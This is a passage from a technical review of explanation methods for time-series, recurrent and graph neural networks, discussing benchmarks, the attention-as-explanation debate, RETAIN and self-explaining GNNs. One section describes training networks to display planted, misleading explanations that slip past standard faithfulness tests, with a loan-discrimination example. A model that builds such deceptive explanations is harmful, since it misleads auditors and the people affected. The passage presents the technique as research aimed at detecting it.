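Suppose removing hour 3 changes the map by a total of 4, removing only the temperature at hour 3 changes it by 3, and removing only the heart rate changes it by 0.5. The temperature then scores 4 × 3 = 12 and the heart rate scores 4 × 0.5 = 2. If removing hour 2 changes the map by less than the threshold, everything at hour 2 scores 0.

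On the TCN, adding TSR to the plain gradient raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 for a block in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 for a moving block. Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, was the best of the other methods, with 0.344 and 0.288. For the other architectures, Ismail and colleagues show example maps that look better after rescaling, except with methods that add noise to the input. TSR may therefore help with recurrent networks, but these figures don't measure by how much.

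Because TSR measures changes in the map instead of the output, it scores every cell at zero when applied to the gradients of a linear network. Those gradients are the same for every input, so removing a step leaves the map unchanged. Real networks aren't linear, but the example shows how much TSR's scores depend on the underlying method.

TSR's main practical drawback is the amount of computation it needs. With 50 steps and 50 features, it computes 2,550 maps if every step passes the threshold, or about 300 if one step in ten does. A faster version needs only 100 maps, because it computes one score for each step and one for each feature, then multiplies the scores. This suits the benchmark, where many of the informative regions are rectangular blocks. But if temperature matters only at hour 3 and lactate only at hour 5, the product also gives high scores to temperature at hour 5 and lactate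 at hour 3. *WinTSR* (2024) extends TSR by rescaling feature scores over a window of past steps, and tests the method on newer time-series models, including one built on a language model.

Some NeurIPS reviewers of *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) questioned whether the benchmark resembles real time series. One of the four objected that six of the seven datasets were images with one axis read as time, and raised the paper's score only from 3 to 4 after the authors replied. The objection doesn't fit the published version, in which only the digits are images and the noise comes from time-series processes, including the Gaussian processes that the reviewer had asked for. A weaker form of the objection still applies, because the benchmark generates each feature independently and adds the signal as a block, whereas a patient's heart rate and blood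 pressure tend to move together and may change gradually. Another reviewer doubted that the data covered most of the problems in real series, and noted that the paper gives little guidance on choosing the threshold.

### When deletions cancel out

On real data, the usual test removes the highest-scoring points all at once and measures how much the prediction changes. Jang and colleagues argue that this penalises methods that correctly identify evidence both for and against a prediction. Suppose a network predicts that a patient has a 0.6 probability of dying. Reading A adds 0.3 to this, reading B subtracts 0.3, and readings C and D add 0.05 each. A good explanation ranks A and B first.

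| Removed | Start | After one | After both | Change overall | Sum of single changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| C, then D | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Removing both points at once makes the worse ranking look better, because the effects of A and B cancel. The measure behind the earlier TIMING scores, the cumulative prediction difference (CPD), avoids this by adding up the changes from one deletion to the next:

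$$\mathrm{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\| F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1}) \big\|_1$$

Here $x_k$ is the series without the $k$ points with the largest absolute scores, and $F$ lists the probabilities of all the classes. The double bars sum the absolute changes over the classes. With two classes, each change counts twice, so the rankings in the example score 1.2 and 0.2.

Jang and colleagues demonstrated the bias with a single set of integrated gradients for a recurrent network that predicts deaths in intensive care. When they removed the top 10% of points by absolute value, 97.4% of the predictions stayed the same. When they instead removed the top 10% ranked from most positive to most negative, 85.5% stayed the same, a better score on the old test than that of any recent method in the comparison. Both rankings used the same attributions, so the gain came entirely from removing points that pushed the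 prediction in the same direction.

Using CPD changed the ranking of the methods. The table gives results for the same task, and its first column shows results after removing 20% of the points at once. A good method has a low value in the first column and a high CPD.

| Method | Predictions unchanged | CPD, 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| ContraLSP | 92.1% | 0.013 |
| Extrmask | 93.2% | 0.204 |
| Dynamask | 97.4% | 0.052 |
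| Integrated gradients | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |
| WinIT | 98.9% | 0.020 |
| FIT | 99.1% | 0.015 |

ContraLSP fell from first to last of the 14 methods in the full comparison. Jang and colleagues also removed the lowest-ranked points first, which should hardly affect the prediction. With Extrmask and ContraLSP, it affected the prediction considerably, because both methods neglect evidence against the prediction.

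CPD has weaknesses too. This test replaced removed points with zero, which is also the baseline for integrated gradients, so it could favour that method. But integrated gradients still beat Extrmask, by 0.243 to 0.154, when Jang and colleagues removed 10% of the points and replaced them with averages. CPD adds up every change in the output, including erratic changes caused by partly deleted series that don't resemble any real patient's data. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a method can inflate its score by alternating between points that support the prediction and points that oppose it.

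CPD and tests that use a known answer also give different results, much as fidelity and planted motifs do on graphs. On a synthetic dataset where the relevant feature switches over time, ContraLSP had a recall score of 0.851 and TIMING 0.434, but TIMING had the higher CPD. Jang and colleagues favour CPD because the network may not have used the feature that generated the label.

These results come mainly from a GRU, so they apply directly to recurrent networks. In the tests by Poerner and colleagues, gradient methods did poorly mainly on the LSTM, and integrated gradients came within a point of LRP on the GRU, so the two sets of results are compatible. This suggests that gradient methods are a reasonable choice for a GRU but riskier for an LSTM. Jang and colleagues didn't test LRP, so we can't tell from their study whether it would have done even better.

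### From one five-minute step to the next

An intensive-care model may update its prediction every few minutes, and each prediction needs its own explanation. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, studied a model that predicts whether a patient's circulation will fail within 12 hours. They trained it on over 23,000 hospital stays from the HiRID dataset. Each record covers a week in five-minute steps, with 231 features. The model was a transformer rather than a recurrent network, and it attended only to past and present readings.

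One study applied 14 attribution methods to data from two patients and compared the maps for two consecutive time steps during a circulatory failure. With gradient, occlusion and permutation methods, the maps differed greatly between the two steps, although a patient's state should change little in five minutes. Gradient methods assigned nearly all the attribution to the newest readings and almost none to earlier ones, so their maps couldn't show what had built up before the failure. It was also unclear how to combine the maps, since one week of data produces 2,016 of them, with a total of about 939 million scores for a single class.

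Some difference between consecutive maps is normal, however. If every reading is 1, the recurrent network that halves its state at each step and adds the new input gets a contribution of 1 from the newest reading, ½ from the one before it, and ¼ from the one before that. At the next step, every old reading's contribution halves, although nothing about the patient has changed. Comparing the maps cell by cell would show a large difference, while comparing them by how long ago each reading arrived would show none.

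Some maps from occlusion and permutation methods also gave importance to readings taken after the prediction. This model can't use those readings, so the error must lie in how the maps were computed or interpreted.

FIT's maps also jumped from step to step, which Yadav and Subbian attribute to its focus on sudden shifts in the prediction. They recommend the learned masks Dynamask and ExtremalMask (Extrmask in the table above) instead. These masks changed more smoothly and gave higher scores shortly before the failure began. Users can also add constraints, such as a penalty on unrealistic replacements.

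The smoothness is weak evidence for the masks, because Dynamask penalises abrupt changes and so produces smooth maps even if the network relies on the newest reading. Yadav and Subbian judged the maps by eye and didn't test whether they were faithful. Jang and colleagues did measure faithfulness on intensive-care data, and both masks scored well below integrated gradients. Another reason for doubt is that the maps explain steps during organ failure. The task requires predictions only while a patient is not already in failure, so the network's output at those steps may mean little.

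Combining maps is also difficult for any recurrent network with an output at every step. The blank areas could be worse in a recurrent network, because its gradients have to pass through every step between an input and the output. This is a guess until someone repeats the comparison on a recurrent network.

### Inputs that carry each other's information

Successive readings usually resemble each other, so an early reading can predict the output even if the network ignores it. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* examines whether attribution methods can distinguish such readings from those the network uses. It covers global explanations, which summarise a model's behaviour over many series, and proposes a standard called DAG-faithfulness (DAG: directed acyclic graph). The graph has an arrow from an input to the forecast if the input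 still affects the forecast once all the other inputs are known. An explanation meets the standard if the inputs it scores above a threshold give an equivalent graph.

The theoretical argument is about marginal influence, meaning how much the expected output shifts when only one input is known. Suppose $x_2$ equals $x_1$ plus zero-mean noise. One model outputs $x_2$, and another outputs $x_2 - 2x_1$. If we know only $x_1$, we expect the first to output $x_1$ and the second to output $-x_1$. The shifts are equally large, so a score that records only their size is the same for both models, even though the first ignores $x_1$ and the second uses it.

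The experiments used three simple formulas with two readings. The first ignores $x_1$, the second uses it, and the third uses it in a way that makes no difference on any real series, as in the earlier example of two networks that agree on all real data. By the study's standard, $x_1$ should score zero for the first and third formulas and above zero for the second.

| Method | Ignores $x_1$ | Uses $x_1$ | No difference on real data |
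|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Saliency | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, correctly gave $x_1$ zero in the first column. This contradicts the study's proof sketch, in which Shapley values give $x_1$ a nonzero value there however one fills in missing inputs. That is true if the replacements depend on the inputs that remain, because $x_1$ then helps to predict $x_2$. But if the replacements are drawn independently of those inputs, $x_1$ gets zero, because adding it to a formula that ignores it never changes the output.

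Of the three methods the study rates highest, FIT and WinIT gave zero in every column, as would a method that never ran the model. FIT's zero for the second formula is unsurprising because FIT can't handle delayed effects, but WinIT was designed to handle them. Dynamask passed all three tests only because its score of 0.01 counted as detecting $x_1$, although the same score counted as an error for TS-MULE in the first column. The study suggests recording influence separately for each source, target and delay, but doesn't give a way to compute scores that would meet its standard.

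The experiments used formulas rather than trained networks. A recurrent network could learn to compute something close to any of these formulas, so the same errors can occur there, but the experiments don't show how often they do. A developer can check one case in a real recurrent network by changing an early reading while holding the others fixed. If none of the changes tried affects the output, a high score for that reading probably reflects its correlation with the others.

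## Can a network be built to give its own explanation?

Most of the methods so far explain a network that somebody has already trained, which leaves open whether the explainer describes what the network does. An alternative is to design the network so that one step of its own calculation doubles as the explanation. The oldest candidate is attention, in which a network gives each item a positive weight, makes the weights add up to 1, and passes on the weighted average. In a recurrent network that classifies text, the items are the hidden states:

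$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat y = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight on step $t$, and $\theta$ contains the weights of the output layer. The weight $\alpha_t$ applies to a hidden state, which holds information about other words as well as word $t$, so it may not reflect the importance of word $t$ itself. In the earlier sequence 4, 2, 1, where the network halves its state at each step, the hidden states were 4, 4 and 3. If attention puts all its weight on the last state, the output is 3 and each input contributes 1, but the attention map highlights only the last input.

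### Attention over a medical record

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, avoided this problem by keeping the recurrence out of the states that attention combines. RETAIN makes predictions from a patient's visits, each of which is a list of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures:

1. A linear layer turns the codes $x_j$ of visit $j$ into a vector $v_j = W_{emb}x_j$, which contains nothing from other visits.
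2. One recurrent network reads the visits and gives each a weight $\alpha_j$. The weights add up to 1.
3. A second recurrent network gives each visit a list $\beta_j$ of numbers between −1 and 1, one for each entry of $v_j$.
4. The output layer, with weights $W$, makes the prediction from $\sum_j \alpha_j\,\beta_j \odot v_j$.

Both recurrent networks read backwards from the latest visit. If they read forwards, the first visit would get the same $\beta$ and the same raw attention score at every later prediction, whatever had happened since.

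Once the attention weights are known, the score before the final sigmoid is a plain sum, so it splits exactly into a constant and one contribution per code. For code $k$ in visit $j$, the contribution is

$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\, W\big(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\big)\, x_{j,k}$$

Suppose each vector is a single number and $W = 1$. A skin disorder in an early visit has an embedding of 1, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, so it contributes 0.1. A heart valve disease in the latest visit has an embedding of 2, with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.9$, so it contributes 1.44.

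The design did not reduce accuracy in a test on 3,884 patients with heart failure and 28,903 controls. RETAIN had an AUC of 0.871, the same as an ordinary recurrent network, compared with 0.790 for logistic regression on counts of the codes. The evidence for its explanations is weaker because it comes from one patient's record. In that record, old skin complaints contributed little to the prediction and recent heart problems contributed a lot, as a doctor would expect.

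When Choi and colleagues added two heart drugs to the record, the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. The drugs had negative contributions, but the contributions of the valve disease and the irregular heartbeat shrank too. A code's contribution can change only through the attention weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the drugs must have altered those weights. The formula holds the weights fixed, so it leaves this part of the drugs' effect out of their contributions. The signal-take-all rule for LSTMs has the same weakness because it assigns no relevance to gates.

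### The dispute over attention

Most recurrent networks with attention lack RETAIN's linear embedding. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested such networks, mainly bidirectional LSTMs, which read a text in both directions. They reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the predictions.

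For the first test, they ranked the words by attention, by the size of the gradient, and by how much the output changed when they removed each word. Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the average τ between attention and the other measures for one class in each dataset. The last column is for a network that processes each word separately before attention combines them.

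| Texts | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: word removal | Separate words: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital notes on anemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

On the same texts, attention agreed much better with the gradient when each state held only one word, so the weak agreement in the LSTM probably arises because its hidden states mix words. But the measures that attention was compared with are also open to doubt. The gradient measure amounts to the size of gradient×input. In the topic test by Poerner and colleagues, both gradient×input and removing single words did much worse than LRP on the LSTM.

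For the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste". Weights that emphasised "was" instead gave the same prediction, and shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They concluded that attention weights do not show which words were responsible for a prediction.

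Finding other attention weights that give the same output doesn't prove that the original map was wrong. For the sequence 4, 2, 1, the first two hidden states are both 4, so moving all the attention from the first to the second leaves the output at 4. With attention on the first state, the whole output comes from the first input, as the map indicates. With attention on the second state, half the output comes from each of the first two inputs, and the map misses the first.

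Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first test convincing but objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the trained layer that computes them and chosen new ones for each text separately, so they had not shown that any single network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one explanation of a prediction, not necessarily the only one.

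They first checked whether the networks needed attention. Giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes in hospital notes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for news topics. They argued that where attention makes so little difference, its weights can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. They also trained the same network from eight random starts. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights already varied a lot between runs, which makes the altered weights for these patients less remarkable. It also means that a doctor could see different explanations from equally good networks.

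They then trained complete networks, called adversaries, to keep the original predictions but attend to different words. To compare the attention weights, they used each set to guide a simple network that reads each word without its context. The table gives that network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
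| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights were useful to another network, so they were not arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much less useful on three of the four tasks, but just as useful on anemia. The test shows that the weights carry information about the task, but not that the LSTM relied on the highlighted words. The LSTM had processed the whole text before it set the weights, so their pattern could also have encoded its prediction.

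The two papers are therefore compatible. Attention in these LSTMs is informative about the task, but it does not reliably rank words by their influence on a prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants such a ranking should prefer attention to methods designed to produce one. I see no good reason to prefer it for a standard recurrent network.

### Adding up attention in a graph network

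In a graph attention network (GAT), each node's new state is a weighted average over its neighbours and itself. People who use these weights as explanations have usually averaged each edge's weight over the layers. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, show why this is wrong, using a two-layer GAT and the edge from node 40 to node 27. Node 27 is the one whose prediction they explain, and the edge reaches it by two routes:

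```
input             layer 1            layer 2

node 40 --0.9---> node 27 --0.25---> node 27
                  node 40 --0.25---> node 27
```

The edge has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. The second layer also multiplies whatever node 27 has gathered by 0.25, so the edge's total is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475, while the average of its two weights is 0.575.

The error can be larger for distant edges. Suppose an edge from node 70 to node 40 also has weights of 0.9 and 0.25. Its average is again 0.575, but in the second layer it can no longer affect node 27. Its only route to node 27 is through node 40, so its total is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225.

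Their method, GATT, computes this total for any edge from $i$ to $j$ and any target $v$. With $A(m)$ the matrix of attention weights in layer $m$ of $L$,

$$\phi^{v}_{i,j} = \sum_{m=1}^{L}\big[A(L)\cdots A(m+1)\big]_{v,j}\,\big[A(m)\big]_{j,i}$$

The first factor adds up the routes from $j$ to the target through the remaining layers (for the last layer it is 1 if $j$ is the target and 0 otherwise). The score therefore depends on the target, which answers Ying and colleagues' objection that raw attention weights are the same whichever node is being explained. But the content of the messages does not affect the score. If the node with three red, one blue and two grey neighbours attended to all of them equally, all six edges would get the same score.

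Shin and colleagues compared GATT's scores with the drop in predicted probability when they weakened one edge at a time. For GAT, the correlation across seven real datasets was 0.69 to 0.88, compared with 0.05 to 0.37 for the layer average. For GATv2, a later version, GATT's correlation was only 0.03 to 0.27. They weakened an edge by setting its attention score to zero before the softmax, the step that turns scores into weights. This lowers the weight only if the score was positive, which might account for some of the weak results. On the synthetic infection task, GATT recovered the true path with an AUC of 0.998 for GAT and 0.863 for GATv2. Their conclusion that attention-based GNNs are "highly explainable" fits GAT much better than GATv2.

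### Selecting first and predicting second

Attention weights show how a network mixes messages, but a low weight still lets some information through. A self-explaining GNN is stricter. A selector $e$ scores each edge or node between 0 and 1, and a classifier $g$ predicts from the masked graph alone:

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

GNNExplainer's masks look similar, but here the classifier trains on masked graphs from the start, so a masked graph is a familiar input. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, write the training loss in a form that covers several designs:

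$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(Y, \hat{Y} \mid G_s) + \beta\, R(G_s)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy of the prediction from the selected graph $G_s$. The second penalises explanations that include too much, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty.

The penalty in SMGNN is the mean edge score. If two of ten edges have a score of 1 and the rest 0, the penalty is 0.2, and lowering any score reduces it. GSAT instead uses the penalty described earlier for TimeX++, which pulls every score towards a fixed probability $r$. With $r = 0.5$, scores of 0 and 1 receive the same penalty, so irrelevant edges tend to stay in the explanation at reduced weight, whereas SMGNN would remove them.

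The attraction of both designs is that the classifier can use only what the selector passes on. The selector, however, reads the whole graph.

### Perfect predictions with irrelevant explanations

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, a 2026 paper by Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, shows how badly this can go wrong. In its main example, every graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one isolated green node and one isolated violet node. The label is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red ones and 0 otherwise. The green and violet nodes appear in every graph, so they carry no information about the label. But suppose the selector and the classifier work like this:

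| Graph | Selector returns | Classifier predicts |
|---|---|---|
| at least as many red nodes as blue | green node | 0 |
| more blue nodes than red | violet node | 1 |

The network is always right. The selector does all the counting and uses the green and violet nodes to encode the answer, which the classifier only decodes. A user who asks why the network predicted 1 is told that the violet node was responsible. Another network could swap the two colours and be just as accurate, but its explanation for predicting 1 would be the green node.

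The theorem generalises this example. Call a set of nodes $\{z_y\}$, one for each class $y$, an anchor set if all of them occur in every graph, and let $\phi(G)$ be the true label. Assume that the selector is "hard", so each score takes either its highest or its lowest value. Then the selector and classifier

$$e(G) = z_{\phi(G)}, \qquad g(z_y) = y$$

achieve the lowest possible expected loss for GSAT, SMGNN and three other designs. The penalty $R$ offers no protection, because a single node is as small as a non-empty explanation can be. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues extend the argument to groups of nodes and to subgraphs, so the data need not contain one node per class that occurs everywhere.

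The theorem proves that such solutions exist but doesn't show that training will find them. To test whether someone could deliberately train a network to reach one, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues added a loss term that pushed the scores of chosen irrelevant nodes to 1 and all other scores to 0. They tested this on the coloured graphs, handwritten digits turned into graphs, the MUTAG molecules, and sentences with an isolated comma and full stop added. The chosen nodes included background pixels in the digits and punctuation in the sentences.

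In 11 of 12 combinations of network and dataset, the explanations matched the planted ones with an F1 score above 92%. The exception was SMGNN on sentences, at 59%. Accuracy never fell by more than two percentage points, and DIR's accuracy on the digits rose from 42% to 95%, because passing an encoded answer was easier than learning to select the digit.

The same attack can make a network give plausible but misleading explanations. A bank could train a network that rejects loan applicants partly on a protected attribute but displays their income as the reason. The attack requires control over the training, which the bank has.

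### Why faithfulness measures miss it

The usual measures rerun the whole network, selector included, on an altered graph. In the coloured example, each of them has a blind spot:

- Robust fidelity-minus deletes only edges, but the label depends on the number of nodes of each colour. The prediction never changes, so the explanation looks sufficient.
- Fidelity-minus is fooled by the green node. Alone, it makes a graph with no red and no blue nodes, which counts as a tie, so the selector returns green again and the explanation passes.
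- Measures of necessity take away the classifier's signal, so the output changes and the irrelevant node looks necessary.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues ran such tests on the networks with planted explanations, all of which should have been rejected, and counted how many each test rejected. Several tests rejected almost none on at least one dataset, including robust fidelity-minus on the coloured graphs, fidelity-minus on the sentences and fidelity-plus on the molecules.

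Their own measure, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), looks for the largest change in the output over all graphs between the explanation $R$ and the full graph $G$:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\, g(e(G'))\big)$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. Suppose a graph has three red and five blue nodes, so the explanation is the violet node. Deleting three blue nodes leaves the explanation intact but puts red in the majority, and the prediction changes. That exposes the explanation as insufficient.

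There are too many such graphs to try them all, so the experiments used 50 per explanation. EST rejected about half or more of the planted explanations in every case where another measure rejected almost none. With more attempts, its rejection rate in one analysis rose to about 65%, while the other measures levelled off at 17% or lower. A single bad explanation can still pass, but an auditor should be concerned about a network whose explanations fail half the time.

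EST can reject a faithful explanation if one of the altered graphs is so unusual that the network misclassifies it. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues accept this because they consider a false alarm less harmful than deceiving the user. Like robust fidelity, EST also can't detect padding.

### Bad explanations without an attacker

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues then trained the networks normally, with settings that favoured small explanations. The table gives accuracy and the share of explanations each measure rejected, in percent.

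| Data | Network | Accuracy | EST | Fidelity-minus | Robust fidelity-minus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured graphs | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| Coloured graphs | DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.7 | 30.3 |
| Coloured graphs | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 |
| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 |
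| Molecules | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 | 50.3 |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sentences | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 14.4 |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 |

EST rejected about half or more of the explanations in seven of these ten cases. Pictures of the explanations support the rejections in several cases. SMGNN highlighted green and violet nodes in the coloured graphs and background pixels around the digits, while DIR picked punctuation and filler words. The evidence is less clear for the molecules, because the networks highlighted single atoms that were weakly related to the label, and a molecule with pieces missing may simply confuse the network.

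The low rejection rates need checking too. GSAT found the digits and SMGNN found emotional words, which are good results. But GSAT's perfect score on sentences doesn't show that it can pick out the important words, because it returned the entire sentence every time.

The experiment also used unusual settings. DIR keeps a fixed share of the nodes, and Azzolin, Teso and colleagues cut that share from 50% to 1% on the coloured graphs and from 60% to 10% on the sentences. With so few nodes kept, passing the answer in code may have been the only way to stay accurate. The experiment shows that this can happen under strong pressure for short explanations, but not how often it happens with ordinary settings.

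### Running the network on its own explanation

If an explanation contains everything a network relied on, the network should select the same edges again when run on that explanation. Tai and colleagues studied why it often doesn't. The selector scores each edge using the states of its two nodes, which depend on messages from their neighbours. Masking the graph changes these messages, so it can change the scores.

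However, some edges' scores hardly change, including those of most edges in the expected explanation. Tai and colleagues propose that training sorts edges into three groups: those with a signal to select them, those with a signal to leave them out, and those with no signal. Edges in the first two groups keep their scores when their surroundings change, while the scores of edges in the third group depend on those surroundings.

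The penalty on size limits how many edges each group can hold. Suppose a graph has ten edges and their scores may add up to at most 4. Edges with a positive signal have an average score of 0.9, edges with a negative signal 0.1 and context-driven edges 0.5. If two edges are positive, up to three can be context-driven, for a total of 3.8. If the limit falls to 3, only one can be context-driven and the rest must be negative. Below 2.6, even two positive edges exceed the limit, and the network loses evidence it needs.

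To test this, Tai and colleagues used SMGNN on BA-2Motifs and compared the change in each edge's score with the average change in its neighbours' scores. With a weak penalty, the scores of motif edges stayed stable, while those of other edges tended to change with their neighbours'. As the penalty grew, the motif edges became more dependent on context. At $\beta = 1$, they could depend on it more than the other edges did, and accuracy fell from 95–97% to 81%.

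The evidence fits the hypothesis but comes from one network and one synthetic dataset, and simpler explanations could account for part of it. Adjacent edges share a node, so a change in that node's state affects both scores. If the scores come from a sigmoid, as they usually do in such masks, the same small change in its input moves a score of 0.5 about five times as much as a score of 0.95. High and low scores would then be more stable than scores near 0.5, even without hidden signals.

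The remedy doesn't depend on the hypothesis. Self-denoising runs the network a second time on its own explanation and lowers the score of any edge whose score has changed. If $m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$ are the two scores, the corrected score is

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|)\, m^{(1)}\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose an irrelevant edge scores 0.9 and then 0.5, and an important one scores 0.8 and then 0.78. With $\eta = 1$, the corrected scores are 0.54 and 0.78, so the important edge moves ahead.

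Tai and colleagues tried this on four kinds of self-explaining network and four datasets. Agreement with the expected explanation improved in all 16 combinations, by up to 3.9 percentage points, while computation increased by 4% to 6%. A rival method that compares five separately trained networks increases it by about 400%. Combining the two methods worked better than the rival method alone.

Fidelity improved in some cases and got worse in others, so the clearest gain is in plausibility. There is reason to expect mixed results for fidelity, since the classifier made its prediction from the original mask and never used the corrected one. Self-denoising therefore turns a built-in explanation into a post-hoc one, unless the developer retrains the classifier on the corrected masks, as Tai and colleagues do in one version.

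Stability also doesn't rule out a meaningless explanation that only encodes the predicted class. In the coloured graphs, running the network on the green node alone returns the green node again, so the explanation is perfectly consistent.

### How much is a built-in explanation worth?

There are still some reasons to build explanation into a network. RETAIN lost no accuracy, selecting a subgraph takes no separate optimisation for each prediction, and GSAT's results on digits show that the selected part can be the right one. But the guarantee covers only the last stage of the network. A self-explaining GNN shows what its classifier received but not why the selector chose it, and in the coloured example all the reasoning is in that choice.

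RETAIN is open to the same objection. Its recurrent networks read the whole record before they set $\beta$, which can be positive or negative. Suppose every patient's record contains a code for a routine blood pressure check. The network could give that code a positive contribution when the rest of the record points to heart failure and a negative one when it doesn't. The contributions would add up exactly to the score, but the doctor would not learn from them why the network gave that score. The formula allows this, although the example patient in Choi and colleagues' paper showed no sign of it.

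Explanations of a whole class also have problems. Some self-explaining GNNs learn typical patterns for each class. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of these networks, ProtGNN and PGIB, failed a test that masked the patterns and measured the effect on predictions. The paper proposes a competing design.

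Adjusting the penalty on explanation size doesn't solve the problem. Tai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a weak penalty left explanations full of irrelevant edges, while Azzolin, Teso and colleagues found meaningless explanations with a strong penalty. Developers should therefore test a self-explaining network from input to output, including its selector, as they would any other explainer.

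A more direct safeguard would be to limit the selector's input. If it scored each node only from that node's own features, the green node would get the same score in every graph, so its score couldn't convey anything about the other nodes. But the selector would also give "good" the same score in "very good" and "not good", because it couldn't use context, which is what makes graph and recurrent networks useful.

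## What have these explanations revealed about models and about the world?

Most of the explanations discussed so far concern a single prediction. To find out what a network has learned in general, a developer would have to read hundreds of them and look for a pattern. Some methods try to describe a whole class directly. Researchers have also used attributions to study grammar, train game-playing programs and look for antibiotics. These uses can test the value of an explanation better than a benchmark score does, because outside evidence may confirm or refute the explanation.

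### Drawing a typical member of a class

*XGNN* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2020) trains a second network to build a graph that maximizes the GNN's predicted probability for a chosen class. The second network starts from one node, such as a carbon atom, and at each step adds an edge between two existing nodes or to a new node. The reward for each step combines the class probability with a check that the graph follows rules the user supplies, such as how many bonds an atom can form. Yuan and colleagues concede that such explanations are less precise than explanations of single examples, but people have far fewer of them to check.

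Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, do without the second network and the hand-written rules. They give every possible edge a probability, draw random graphs much as PGExplainer draws masks, and adjust the probabilities by gradient ascent to maximise

$$\phi_c(G) + \mu\,\cos\big(\psi(G),\ \bar\psi_c\big)$$

Here $\phi_c(G)$ is the score of graph $G$ for class $c$, $\psi(G)$ is the graph's embedding, and $\bar\psi_c$ is the average embedding of the training graphs in that class. The second term keeps the generated graph similar to real ones, and $\mu$ sets its weight. When Wang and Shen left this term out for mutagenic molecules, the generated graphs had a much higher class score but no nitro groups. The nitro groups that usually appear are therefore partly a result of this term. Including it is reasonable if the aim is to describe how the network treats real molecules, but the generated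 graphs then don't show what the network responds to most strongly.

An extreme example of a class also doesn't show where the class boundary lies. For the network that subtracts the number of blue neighbours from the number of red ones, the best graph has as many red neighbours as the size limit allows. A network that only checked for at least one red neighbour could produce the same graph.

*GNNInterpreter* examines a graph convolutional network with a test accuracy of 99.6%. One of the network's classes was House-X, a five-node house with both diagonals drawn in and a different colour for each node. The graph generated to explain this class got a probability of 1 but didn't match the motif. Wang and Shen inferred from the features the two shared that the network checks only how many differently coloured neighbours certain nodes have. They then found eight false motifs that pass this check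 and attached each to the same 5,000 graphs. The network labelled 55% to 88% of these graphs House-X, depending on the motif, compared with 99.8% for the true motif.

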